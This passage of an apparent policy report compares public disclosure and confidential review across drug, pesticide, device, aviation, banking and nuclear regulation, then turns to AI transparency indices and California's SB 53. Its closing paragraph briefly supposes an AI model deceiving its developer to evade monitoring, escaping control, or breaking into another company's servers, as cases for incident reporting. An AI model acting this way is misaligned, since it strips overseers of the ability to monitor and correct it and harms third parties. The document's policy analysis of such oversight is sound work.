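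Requesters can wait years for records even after it is settled that the records aren't secret. In 2021 the group Public Health and Medical Professionals for Transparency asked for the FDA's file on Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine, which the agency estimated at more than 329,000 pages. The FDA offered to process 500 pages a month because its small disclosure staff had to check every page for secrets and personal details. That would have taken almost 55 years. In January 2022 a federal judge in Texas ordered the agency to process 55,000 pages a month instead. The FDA had reviewed the same file in a few months before approving the vaccine, but with far more people.

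### Publishing rejections

When the FDA refuses to approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a complete response letter giving its reasons. Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025) explains that the agency traditionally kept these letters private unless it later approved the drug, because it treated even the existence of an application as confidential. The public therefore depended on the company's account of the rejection.

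Companies often gave incomplete public accounts of why the FDA had refused their products. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 refusal letters with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 reasons for refusal, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, about 14%. The figures appear in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner.

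In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 old letters. In September it released 89 more, about drugs that were still awaiting approval or that their makers had withdrawn. It also promised to publish future letters promptly, and said it would remove trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal details but leave the companies' names.

Analysts think companies have become more candid as a result. In BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, described a company that had once kept claiming it did not understand what the FDA wanted. She later obtained the letter and the minutes of the company's meetings with the agency, which showed that the FDA had been clear all along. Disc Medicine, by contrast, released its own letter when it announced a rejection in 2026. Baral's view that companies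 now disclose more is an impression, and she knew of no study that had measured the change.

The FDA's policy of publishing rejection letters has a weak legal basis. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, an American consumer group, supports publication and wants it extended to all the products the FDA regulates, but calls the present legal basis unclear (CSPI, 2026). In BioSpace's *FDA's radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*, Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, described publishing certain letters as "just not legal" under the agency's own regulations.

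In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA for advance notice of each release of rejection letters and ten days to object, according to BioSpace's *Unnamed pharma files citizen petition targeting FDA's trove of rejection letters*. It complained that some published letters contained sensitive details, and that one gave competitors "a roadmap" to approval. The FDA stopped publishing the letters and confirmed the pause only when asked, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. It resumed in July with 14 letters, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused*. By November it appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

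The FDA has been trying to give the policy a firmer legal basis. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* describes a planned rule under which the existence of an application would no longer count as confidential, and the agency has also asked Congress for explicit authority. The commissioner who began the policy left in May 2026, and a disclosure practice that depends on one official's support can end when that official leaves or after a single petition.

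### Europe and Canada

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) goes further than the FDA by publishing clinical study reports without waiting for a request. It adopted this policy, Policy 0070, in 2014 and published the first reports in October 2016. It suspended publication in December 2018 to deal with Brexit, which had forced it to move from London to Amsterdam. It made an exception for Covid-19 products from 2020, and in 2022 it published 206,771 pages from 46 procedures, according to EMA's *Step I scope and updates* (2023).

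EMA restarted Policy 0070 in September 2023 for medicines with new active substances, including those it refused or their makers withdrew. Kirkegaard (2025), a regulatory consultant, writes that since April 2025 the policy has also covered major new uses of existing medicines. It excludes generics and biosimilars, which are close copies of older medicines (Quigley, 2024, *Revised Scope and updated Toolkit*). At the 2023 restart, EMA had no plans to request reports on medicines authorised during the suspension, according to Certara's *Recap of EMA's Policy 0070 Restart Webinar*. By late 2024, doctors had been prescribing some of those medicines for years, and EMA was proposing to include older data (Fernández López, 2024, *Legacy procedures*).

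Anyone can also request documents from EMA under the European Union's general access law. EMA can refuse if release would undermine commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Two companies tried to widen this exception by arguing that EMA should presume entire study reports confidential. PTC Therapeutics objected to the release of a report on its muscular dystrophy drug Translarna, and MSD Animal Health objected to the release of toxicology studies on Bravecto, a flea treatment for dogs.

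The Court of Justice rejected both appeals in January 2020. It held that EMA could examine the documents passage by passage, and that a company that wants to protect a passage must explain specifically how its release would harm the company. The harm must be reasonably foreseeable, and a general fear that competitors might misuse the data is not enough. The question was closer than the ruling might suggest, because Advocate General Hogan, one of the court's advisers, had recommended the opposite result.

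Canada reached a similar position in 2019. A 2014 law allowed the health minister to share companies' confidential information with people who protect or promote health. When the researcher Peter Doshi asked for trial reports on flu drugs and HPV vaccines, Health Canada insisted that he sign a confidentiality agreement. He refused, and in 2018 the Federal Court ruled in his favour. The next year the government adopted regulations under which most clinical information in an application stops being confidential once Health Canada makes its final decision. The exceptions are test methods that only the company uses and information that the company did not use to support the product's proposed use.

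### How a company proposes a redaction

Under Policy 0070, the company first marks the passages it wants removed from the reports it has already given EMA. It must justify each removal in writing by showing that the information is not already public and that its release could damage the company's legitimate economic interests. *EMA Policy on the Publication of Clinical Data* describes EMA's detailed and repeatedly revised guidance on this. The company separately removes details that might identify patients and explains how it did so.

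EMA staff then check each justification. They look for the same facts in published articles, trial registries and the agency's own documents, and reject explanations that would fit any passage. For example, if a company wants to hide the size of a trial because it reveals the company's development strategy, EMA will reject the request if the number is already on a registry. A request to hide the description of an unpublished laboratory method is more likely to succeed. The company can answer EMA's questions and clarify its reasons, but EMA decides. If the company still disagrees, it must ask the EU's General Court to block publication. EMA aims to publish within 120 days of its scientific committee's opinion, according to Mondaq's *EMA Relaunches Policy 0070 on Publication of Clinical Data*.

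EMA's report on the first year of the policy found commercial redactions remaining on about 0.01% of 1.3 million published pages. The share is low partly because EMA was strict about allowing redactions, so it is not an independent measure of how many secrets the reports contained. But companies mostly did not go to court to challenge the redactions EMA refused, though they could have.

Health Canada uses a similar procedure with its own, narrower exceptions. In the United States, a company can label material confidential when it submits it, and the FDA generally asks for the company's views before deciding whether to release information that might qualify. Someone who requested the information can sue for more, and the agency must then justify its redactions. The company can also sue to stop a release. For rejection letters, the FDA has made the redactions itself. Capricor, whose heart-cell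 treatment for muscular dystrophy the agency had turned down, complained that it received no warning before the FDA published its letter.

American officials also have a personal reason to be cautious about disclosure. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who reveals a company's secrets without authority can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, and there is no comparable punishment for withholding too much.

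### Pesticides and food chemicals

European law favours disclosure even more strongly when a chemical enters the environment. In 2017 Heidi Hautala and three other members of the European Parliament asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) for unpublished industry studies of whether the weedkiller glyphosate causes cancer. EFSA withheld the sections on methods and results to protect the companies' commercial interests. In *Hautala v. EFSA* (2019) the General Court annulled the refusal. Farmers spray glyphosate outdoors, so the studies concerned emissions into the environment. EU law presumes that the public interest in disclosing such information outweighs commercial interests, so EFSA could not weigh the two itself.

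The glyphosate dispute also helped produce Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since March 2021 and covers pesticides, food additives, genetically modified crops and other products that EFSA assesses. EFSA now publishes the supporting studies near the start of its assessment, early enough for outsiders to influence the result. The company submits a full version and a public one, and EFSA puts the public one online once the application is valid. A company can request confidentiality only for listed types of information, such as manufacturing processes, and must show that release could significantly harm it. EFSA normally rules on the request within ten weeks. The company can ask EFSA to reconsider and then go to court. Even information that qualifies as confidential loses its protection if it forms part of EFSA's conclusions about foreseeable effects on health.

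The regulation also aims to stop companies from withholding unfavourable studies. Companies and laboratories must notify EFSA of each study before it begins. If a company applies without having notified a study, or leaves out a study it did notify, and has no good reason, EFSA will not accept the application as valid. The company must correct the omission and then wait six months. This delay requires no prosecution or calculation of a fine, and for a company with a product to sell, it can cost more than the penalties available under American law, which the FDA does not impose.

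### Medical devices

European authorities and the public see much less of the evidence on medical devices. Manufacturers of riskier devices hire a notified body, usually a private company that a national government has authorised to check the product and issue a certificate. The manufacturer's technical file and most of the notified body's assessment stay confidential.

An EU database called EUDAMED shows some of the results. Its first modules became compulsory in May 2026, nine years after the law that created the present version, but the modules for serious incidents and clinical studies were not yet compulsory then. The database lists manufacturers, devices and certificates, including those that notified bodies have refused or withdrawn. For implants and other high-risk devices, it is also meant to carry a summary of safety and clinical performance, which the manufacturer writes and the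 notified body checks. A patient can therefore see that an implant has a certificate and read the manufacturer's summary, but cannot see the trial reports that the notified body relied on. Canada's 2019 regulations, by contrast, cover higher-risk devices as well as drugs.

### The regimes compared

| Regime | What the public gets | When | Who decides on redactions | Test for withholding | Penalty for failure |
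|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US trial registry | Trial plans and summary results | At the start, then a year after completion | Law fixes the contents | Few grounds, mainly delay before approval | Fines and lost grants, rarely if ever used |
| US information requests | Whatever the agency releases from its files | Months to years after a request | Agency, then courts | Customarily private, with foreseeable harm | Court order against the agency |
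| FDA rejection letters | Redacted letters | Promptly in theory, with pauses | FDA | Trade secret, confidential or personal | None |
| EMA Policy 0070 | Clinical study reports | Within 120 days of the committee's opinion | EMA, then EU courts | Specific harm to legitimate economic interests | No fine under the policy |
| Health Canada | Clinical reports on drugs and higher-risk devices | After the final decision | Health Canada, then courts | Two narrow exceptions | Little needed, as the ministry holds the file |
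| EFSA | Studies behind an application | Early in the assessment | EFSA, then EU courts | Listed information and significant harm | Application stalls |
| EU device database | Certificates and summaries | After certification | Law fixes the contents | Files are confidential by default | Set by each country |

Disclosure has worked best where the regulator already holds the evidence and publishes it itself. The EMA and Health Canada can publish without waiting for companies, whereas ClinicalTrials.gov depends on sponsors to post their evidence, and the FDA rarely punishes those that don't. But holding the evidence is not enough if a handful of staff have to process it page by page.

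### Costs, delays and innovation

Staff time is the best-documented burden of disclosure. As FDA commissioner, Scott Gottlieb considered publishing rejection letters but decided against it. He later said the obstacle was the staff needed to redact them, not industry objections. EMA stopped publishing for almost five years because it needed its staff elsewhere. The 46 procedures of 2022 averaged about 4,500 pages each, and companies do much of the work of preparing them.

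The claimed harm to innovation is harder to find in the record. PTC and MSD could not persuade the court that particular passages would hurt them, and the petition against the FDA's letters predicted that rivals would benefit but did not show that any had. This does not prove that disclosure is harmless, because a company that abandons a project because rivals might learn from its results leaves no obvious trace. Disclosure can also help innovation, since later companies can avoid repeating published failures. Craven (2026), in *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters*, quotes a researcher who calls rejections "a source of regulatory know[ledge]" for this reason.

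### What would be different for AI

A drug trial has a protocol, a main outcome and an end date, so legislators can specify what a company must register and when its results are due. AI developers test constantly, often change a test while running it, and may use a model version for only a week. A law requiring them to publish "all tests" would lead to either too many files to manage or disputes over what counts as a test. EFSA's rule is easier to adapt than the trial registry. Under a similar rule for AI, developers and outside evaluators could each notify an authority before starting any major test for a dangerous capability, and the authority could compare the two lists.

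Drug companies can also be more open because they have other protection. A patent stops a rival from selling the same molecule, and for several years data exclusivity stops the rival from relying on the first company's trials to win approval for a copy. EMA's terms of use also forbid readers from using the reports to support their own applications. An AI developer's training method often has no protection except secrecy, and it would be hard to prove that a competitor had copied it from a report. This is a good argument for redacting training methods but a poor one for redacting safety test results, from which a competitor can usually learn much less about how to build the model.

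Regulators of medicines and pesticides have the most power over a company before it can sell anything. They can refuse an incomplete application, and they end up with a file that a court or a later government can open. American and European developers can generally release an advanced AI model without anyone's approval, so often no public body holds a complete file. People cannot use an information law to obtain evidence that the government never collected. The timing would also have to change, because EMA's 120 days are a much larger part of an AI model's life than of a medicine's.

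## Confidential review of aircraft, implants, banks and nuclear plants

Passengers, patients and bank customers rarely see the evidence that an aircraft, an implant or a bank is safe, so they rely on others to examine it. Inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, PIP breast implants and Silicon Valley Bank describe in detail how such reviews went wrong. They cannot show how often reviews fail, because governments hold inquiries after disasters. When a confidential review prevents a disaster, there is usually no inquiry and little public record. Evidence from American nuclear plants and NASA's incident reports is more favourable to confidential review, although much of the nuclear evidence comes from the industry itself.

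### Boeing's staff and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. Boeing employees called authorised representatives check the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX under this system in March 2017. Two of the aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

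Both crashes involved MCAS, software that Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines affected its stability. In some conditions MCAS pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor to measure the angle at which the aircraft met the oncoming air. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control.

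The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes safety concerns that Boeing did not pass on to the FAA. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, a flight-control system, activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Four authorised representatives, Boeing employees who act on the FAA's behalf, knew about this test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it a new function might have led to more certification work and pilot training. An authorised representative agreed to the plan. Another representative raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated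 activation, but only inside the company.

In March 2016 two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speed. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed learned of the redesign only after the first crash.

The committee acknowledged that Boeing was not legally required to share the simulator result and that some of the representatives who kept quiet had broken no rule. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In a draft survey of FAA safety staff, 49% of those who replied believed that safety concerns would not be addressed. The committee also found that FAA managers had sometimes sided with Boeing against the agency's own technical experts.

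The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and its Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, had already reached similar conclusions. In October 2019 it reported that Boeing's certification documents had not presented MCAS as a complete system, and that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's representatives.

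Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command. The act also gives the FAA a say in who becomes a representative, bars managers from interfering with representatives' work, and protects whistleblowers at manufacturers. In 2024 an expert panel created by the act found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate through pay decisions.

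The reform kept delegation and tried to get more evidence to the regulator, which makes sense because the FAA had certified the aircraft without seeing some of the most important evidence. But wider disclosure might also have helped. Pilots have the skill to understand a description of MCAS and an obvious reason to read it. The day before the Indonesian crash, the same aircraft began to dive with a different crew. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them which switches would cut power to the controls MCAS was moving. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew never learned about them.

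Embedded evaluators at AI companies are more independent than Boeing's representatives because they aren't employed by the company they evaluate. An AI law that let a developer's own safety staff certify its models would recreate Boeing's arrangement.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical type. It sold them with a European safety mark that depended on approval from its notified body, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. PIP chose and paid TÜV Rheinland to audit its quality system.

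TÜV Rheinland visited the factory repeatedly over about ten years but always announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the unapproved material beforehand. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after doctors had reported unusually many ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had received PIP implants. A French court convicted PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, of fraud in 2013.

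Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that it could have discovered the fraud by inspecting PIP's delivery notes and invoices, according to Brick Court Chambers, a set of London barristers. In 2017 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or check a manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The law firm Bristows notes that the court also expected notified bodies to act with due diligence but left them some discretion over how.

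This ruling gave notified bodies little reason to look for fraud, because a certifier that announces its visits and never checks the accounts may not find the evidence that would oblige it to investigate. The court left compensation for patients to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. In France, however, the highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2018, and the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent in May 2021.

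Surgeons and patients could not know how little the certificate covered. TÜV Rheinland could have stated publicly that it gave notice of its visits and had not examined implants or purchase records. That would have revealed no trade secret, and a careful hospital might have asked for more. An AI evaluator can similarly disclose which checks it did not make, even when it must keep its results confidential.

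The European Commission recommended in 2013 that notified bodies make unannounced visits, and noted that there was no established practice for them. It also advised auditors to compare the quantity of approved raw material a manufacturer had bought or made with the number of finished products. A 2017 regulation required unannounced audits at least once every five years. An AI auditor could similarly compare a developer's total use of computing power with the training runs it has declared.

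### The examiners of Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners found many of Silicon Valley Bank's weaknesses but acted on them too slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco and California's state regulator supervised the bank together. The Federal Reserve chooses and pays its own examiners, and recovers part of the cost through a compulsory charge on the largest banks. Examiners' ratings and letters are secret, and a bank that publishes them without permission breaks federal rules.

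In April 2023 the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. It mainly blamed the bank's managers and board for the failure, but concluded that supervisors had "failed to take forceful enough action". From 2021 the bank had a dedicated supervisory team, which met its managers regularly and read internal risk reports. The Federal Reserve counted 54 formal findings from 2019 onwards, and 31 were still open when the bank failed.

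The bank's official ratings did not reflect these problems. In November 2021 supervisors issued six findings about liquidity, the bank's ability to pay customers who withdrew their money. They considered downgrading the bank that autumn but decided they did not yet have enough support to overturn a satisfactory rating only a few months old. In May 2022 they demanded immediate action on the board, risk management and internal audit. They lowered the ratings in August, which created a presumption that they would also seek a written agreement with the bank to fix the problems. Officials were still drafting the agreement when the bank failed in March 2023.

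Rising interest rates were reducing the value of the bank's bonds. In November 2022 the Federal Reserve (2022) sent the bank a confidential letter that criticised its modelling of interest-rate risk and gave it 45 days to respond. On 1 December the supervisory team warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year and that the bank might have to sell bonds at a loss. In January supervisors agreed to lower its rating for interest-rate risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of the review, but the run came before they did so. On 9 March depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Hewlett (2023), who headed California's financial regulator, told the US Senate that the bank ended the day about $958 million short of cash. Her agency closed it the next morning.

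Staff interviewed for the review described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. Between 2016 and 2022, the assets of American banks grew by 37%, while the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell by 3%. The Federal Reserve's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) separately found that supervision had not kept up with the bank's growth and that examiners should have looked more closely at the risk from rising interest rates.

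Bank supervision also had an "auditor of auditors", the kind of body Brundage and colleagues want for AI. The Federal Reserve Board in Washington grades the regional Reserve Banks on their supervision, and it rated San Francisco's supervision of large banks "Strong" for 2022. But Board staff had taken part in the decisions they were grading. A similar body for AI should take no part in the audits it will later judge.

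It is unclear whether publishing the examiners' findings would have helped. The bank's public accounts already showed large unrealised losses on its bonds, but most depositors did not react until March 2023. Publishing a poor rating might have forced the managers to act, or it might only have started the run earlier. AI companies have a weaker claim to such secrecy, because losing customers does not make a model more dangerous.

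### Bank examiners and embedded evaluators

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk staff and compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators place permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Both kinds of reviewer spend long periods close to the company, but their legal positions are very different.

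| | American bank examiners | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Law; a bank cannot refuse | Agreement with Anthropic |
| Records | All the bank's books and records | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Interviews | Can question staff under oath | Anthropic encourages staff to talk |
| Obstruction | A federal crime | No special criminal penalty |
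| Response to serious problems | Their agencies can fine the bank, remove managers or restrict its business | METR can publish its findings |
| Control of secrecy | The regulator | Anthropic can redact some kinds of information |

The list of excluded records comes from Reuters. A 2006 American law lets banks share privileged legal advice with their examiners and still withhold it from everyone else, so a bank has less reason than an AI company to keep that advice from its examiners. Lawmakers could offer AI developers the same protection.

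METR has one advantage over a bank examiner in that it can publish what it finds and object openly to a redaction. An examiner in San Francisco who thought the Federal Reserve was moving too slowly could not lawfully have warned depositors. But METR cannot order Anthropic to fix a problem, so publication is its main way to put pressure on the company, and each redaction weakens that pressure.

Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, told Global Security Mag that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. He argued that six people could not audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. By the end of 2022, the Federal Reserve had filled 15 of the 20 posts it had approved for supervising Silicon Valley Bank. AI evaluators probably need more staff and stronger powers, but the bank's failure shows that reviewers who have both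 can still hesitate to act.

### Secret grades for nuclear plants

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American nuclear utilities then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they fund. INPO sends teams to inspect each plant and grades it from 1, the best, to 4. It does not publish the grades or the reports.

Secrecy can make this kind of review more candid. A plant manager who expects an admission to appear in the newspaper or in court has a reason to say little, and an inspector may soften a public criticism that could ruin a colleague's career. But secrecy could also make it easier for a company to ignore the criticism, though utilities have strong financial reasons not to.

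American nuclear utilities share liability for serious accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, with a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. Each utility therefore has a direct interest in how well the others run their plants. A poor INPO grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium. *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020) notes that Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own, provides essentially all of their property insurance. Devanney, a blogger who strongly prefers INPO to the government regulator, writes that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

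As a public check, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own inspectors at every plant, publishes their findings and can shut a reactor down. In 1991 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations. GAO found no evidence that the NRC relied on them in place of its own inspections, but in some cases the NRC had not issued a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry.

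The NRC's access to INPO's reports did not extend to the public. A consumer group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, used the Freedom of Information Act to request the NRC's copies, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the agency refuse. INPO had supplied the reports voluntarily, and the judges reasoned that companies might stop volunteering such information if the government released it. Governments that rely on AI companies to volunteer safety evidence face the same problem, and can avoid it only by gaining the power to demand that evidence.

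American nuclear plants have become safer and more reliable since INPO began, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives most of the credit to the utilities' own teams. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) also credits the NRC and its greater focus on the most serious risks. Both accounts come from within the industry. Outsiders cannot check whether plants with poor grades improved faster, because the grades are secret.

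The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years without INPO or the NRC catching it.

AI companies have some of the same reasons as nuclear operators to watch one another, since a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict laws on them all. But they do not have to pay for each other's accidents, and no common insurer charges them more for a poor audit. American regulators also cannot routinely stop a company from training or running a dangerous model. If AI companies copied INPO's secrecy without these pressures, a developer could more easily ignore a bad grade.

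### Protected reports from pilots

In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident a few weeks before, but their company had warned only its own pilots. The FAA then created a national scheme for reporting such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA began to collect the reports instead.

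Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA staff read each report, sometimes call the sender for details, and remove identifying information before adding the report to a public database. The FAA pays for the system but may not use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, a pilot who reported it within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, provided the violation was unintentional and they have not broken the rules recently.

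NASA protects the people who report hazards and publishes what they describe, so researchers and other pilots can use the reports as well as the FAA. After the 737 MAX crash in Ethiopia, journalists searched NASA's database and found complaints American pilots had made months earlier. One captain had written in November 2018 that the aircraft's manual was badly inadequate. The reports had not led anyone to ground the aircraft, but they gave the public evidence that came from neither Boeing nor the FAA.

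The database cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary. It also operates alongside compulsory accident investigations, and the FAA can still punish deliberate violations. Without those safeguards, a promise not to punish could protect reckless conduct as well as honest mistakes.

A neutral body could run a similar system for AI, where engineers would report failed safeguards or unexpected model behaviour and other companies could read the reports. Anonymity would be harder to protect than in aviation. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but perhaps only a few dozen people know about a particular incident at an AI company, and their employer might recognise it from even a short description. The body would probably have to delay some reports or combine similar ones, and engineers would need legal protection in case their employer identified them anyway.

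## What AI developers publish about safety

AI has no equivalent of the FDA's files on drug trials, so researchers have scored developers' safety documents on what they contain.

### Scores for openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a question about one piece of information, and a company earns a point if it discloses enough to answer it. Thirty-four indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model itself, including tests for dangerous behaviour, and 36 concern its distribution and use. The researchers asked companies to write their own reports. Six did not, so the researchers collected public information about them, partly with an AI agent.

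The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Mistral's score fell 37 points in a year, Meta's fell 29 and OpenAI's fell 14.

Some of this fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators stricter and added four companies, including the two that scored lowest. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also dropped from 74% to 30%. Many companies had used their 2024 reports to disclose information they had never published, so lower participation reduces scores even if no company has withdrawn anything. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, although it remained one of the top three.

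Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. This differs from Grossman's model, in which every seller with good news would disclose it.

The total is also a poor guide to openness about danger, because a point for disclosing water use counts as much as a point for testing risks before release. Companies usually reported some test results but seldom gave enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so readers could not tell whether a model had in effect seen the questions beforehand.

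In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) chose 20 test reports published between October 2023 and February 2025 by developers, government institutes, and the private evaluators METR and Apollo Research. They scored each report on nine elements, giving 0 points for omitting an element, 1 for covering it minimally and 2 for covering it fully.

| Element of the report | Average score (out of 2) |
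|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| Scope and goal of the tests | 1.25 |
| Test procedure | 1.15 |
| Reasons for the choice of methods | 1.10 |
| Review and feedback | 1.10 |
| Testers' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access, computing power and time | 0.35 |
| Selection and payment of testers, conflicts of interest | 0.15 |

The last line is the most worrying, since the Gujarat experiment showed how much can depend on who picks and pays the auditor. Only three reports scored above zero on it. All three came from developers, and they tended to discuss the people hired to provide human comparison scores, not the evaluators. The reports from METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes all scored zero. None of the 20 reports stated what change to a model would make its results out of date.

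A smaller 2026 study, Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check*, tested whether outsiders could verify developers' claims using only the information released with them. It covered 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 developers, and only 21% of the claims were directly verifiable. The usual obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test and lack of access to the materials needed to run it. Chaudhury presents the study as a proof of concept, and a different selection of claims could easily produce a different percentage.

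None of these scores measures whether a document is true. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report that admitted nobody had reviewed it and explained why. A careless test that is thoroughly documented can therefore outscore a good test that is described badly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 published results, partly separates the quality of the documentation from the quality of the test by rating completeness and reproducibility separately. But even a reproducible result can mislead if the developer left out worse ones. Anthropic's public risk report of August understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research, yet most scoring schemes would still have counted it as disclosure.

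Governments would struggle to check the documents too. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) examines a separate California law on training data and finds that the general statistics the law calls for are too vague to verify, even with access to the model. The paper adds that agencies have few if any AI experts, so people who sue the developer may have to prove that a disclosure is false.

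### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces the legislature's reasoning that leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of those risks and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

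A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The published version must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

SB 53 gives redaction statements legal force, but it is weaker than the EMA's rules for medicines, which let the agency decide what is redacted. Under SB 53 the developer decides, no official has to approve the redactions, and no clause lets a strong public interest override a trade secret. The duty to keep the full text matters because it gives the state's attorney general something to demand later if a published document looks misleading.

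The rule also covers only documents that developers publish to comply with the act. It does not obviously extend to reports by outside evaluators, such as METR's November assessment of Anthropic. For those reports, the burden of justification often falls on the evaluator instead. *total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that evaluators have to justify in advance "every scrap of information" they want to make public.

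Some of the most sensitive evidence goes only to the state of California. Large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, normally every three months. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary of incidents. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act does not specify what information about internal models developers must disclose.

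The definition of an incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system could break into another company's servers without qualifying under either rule.

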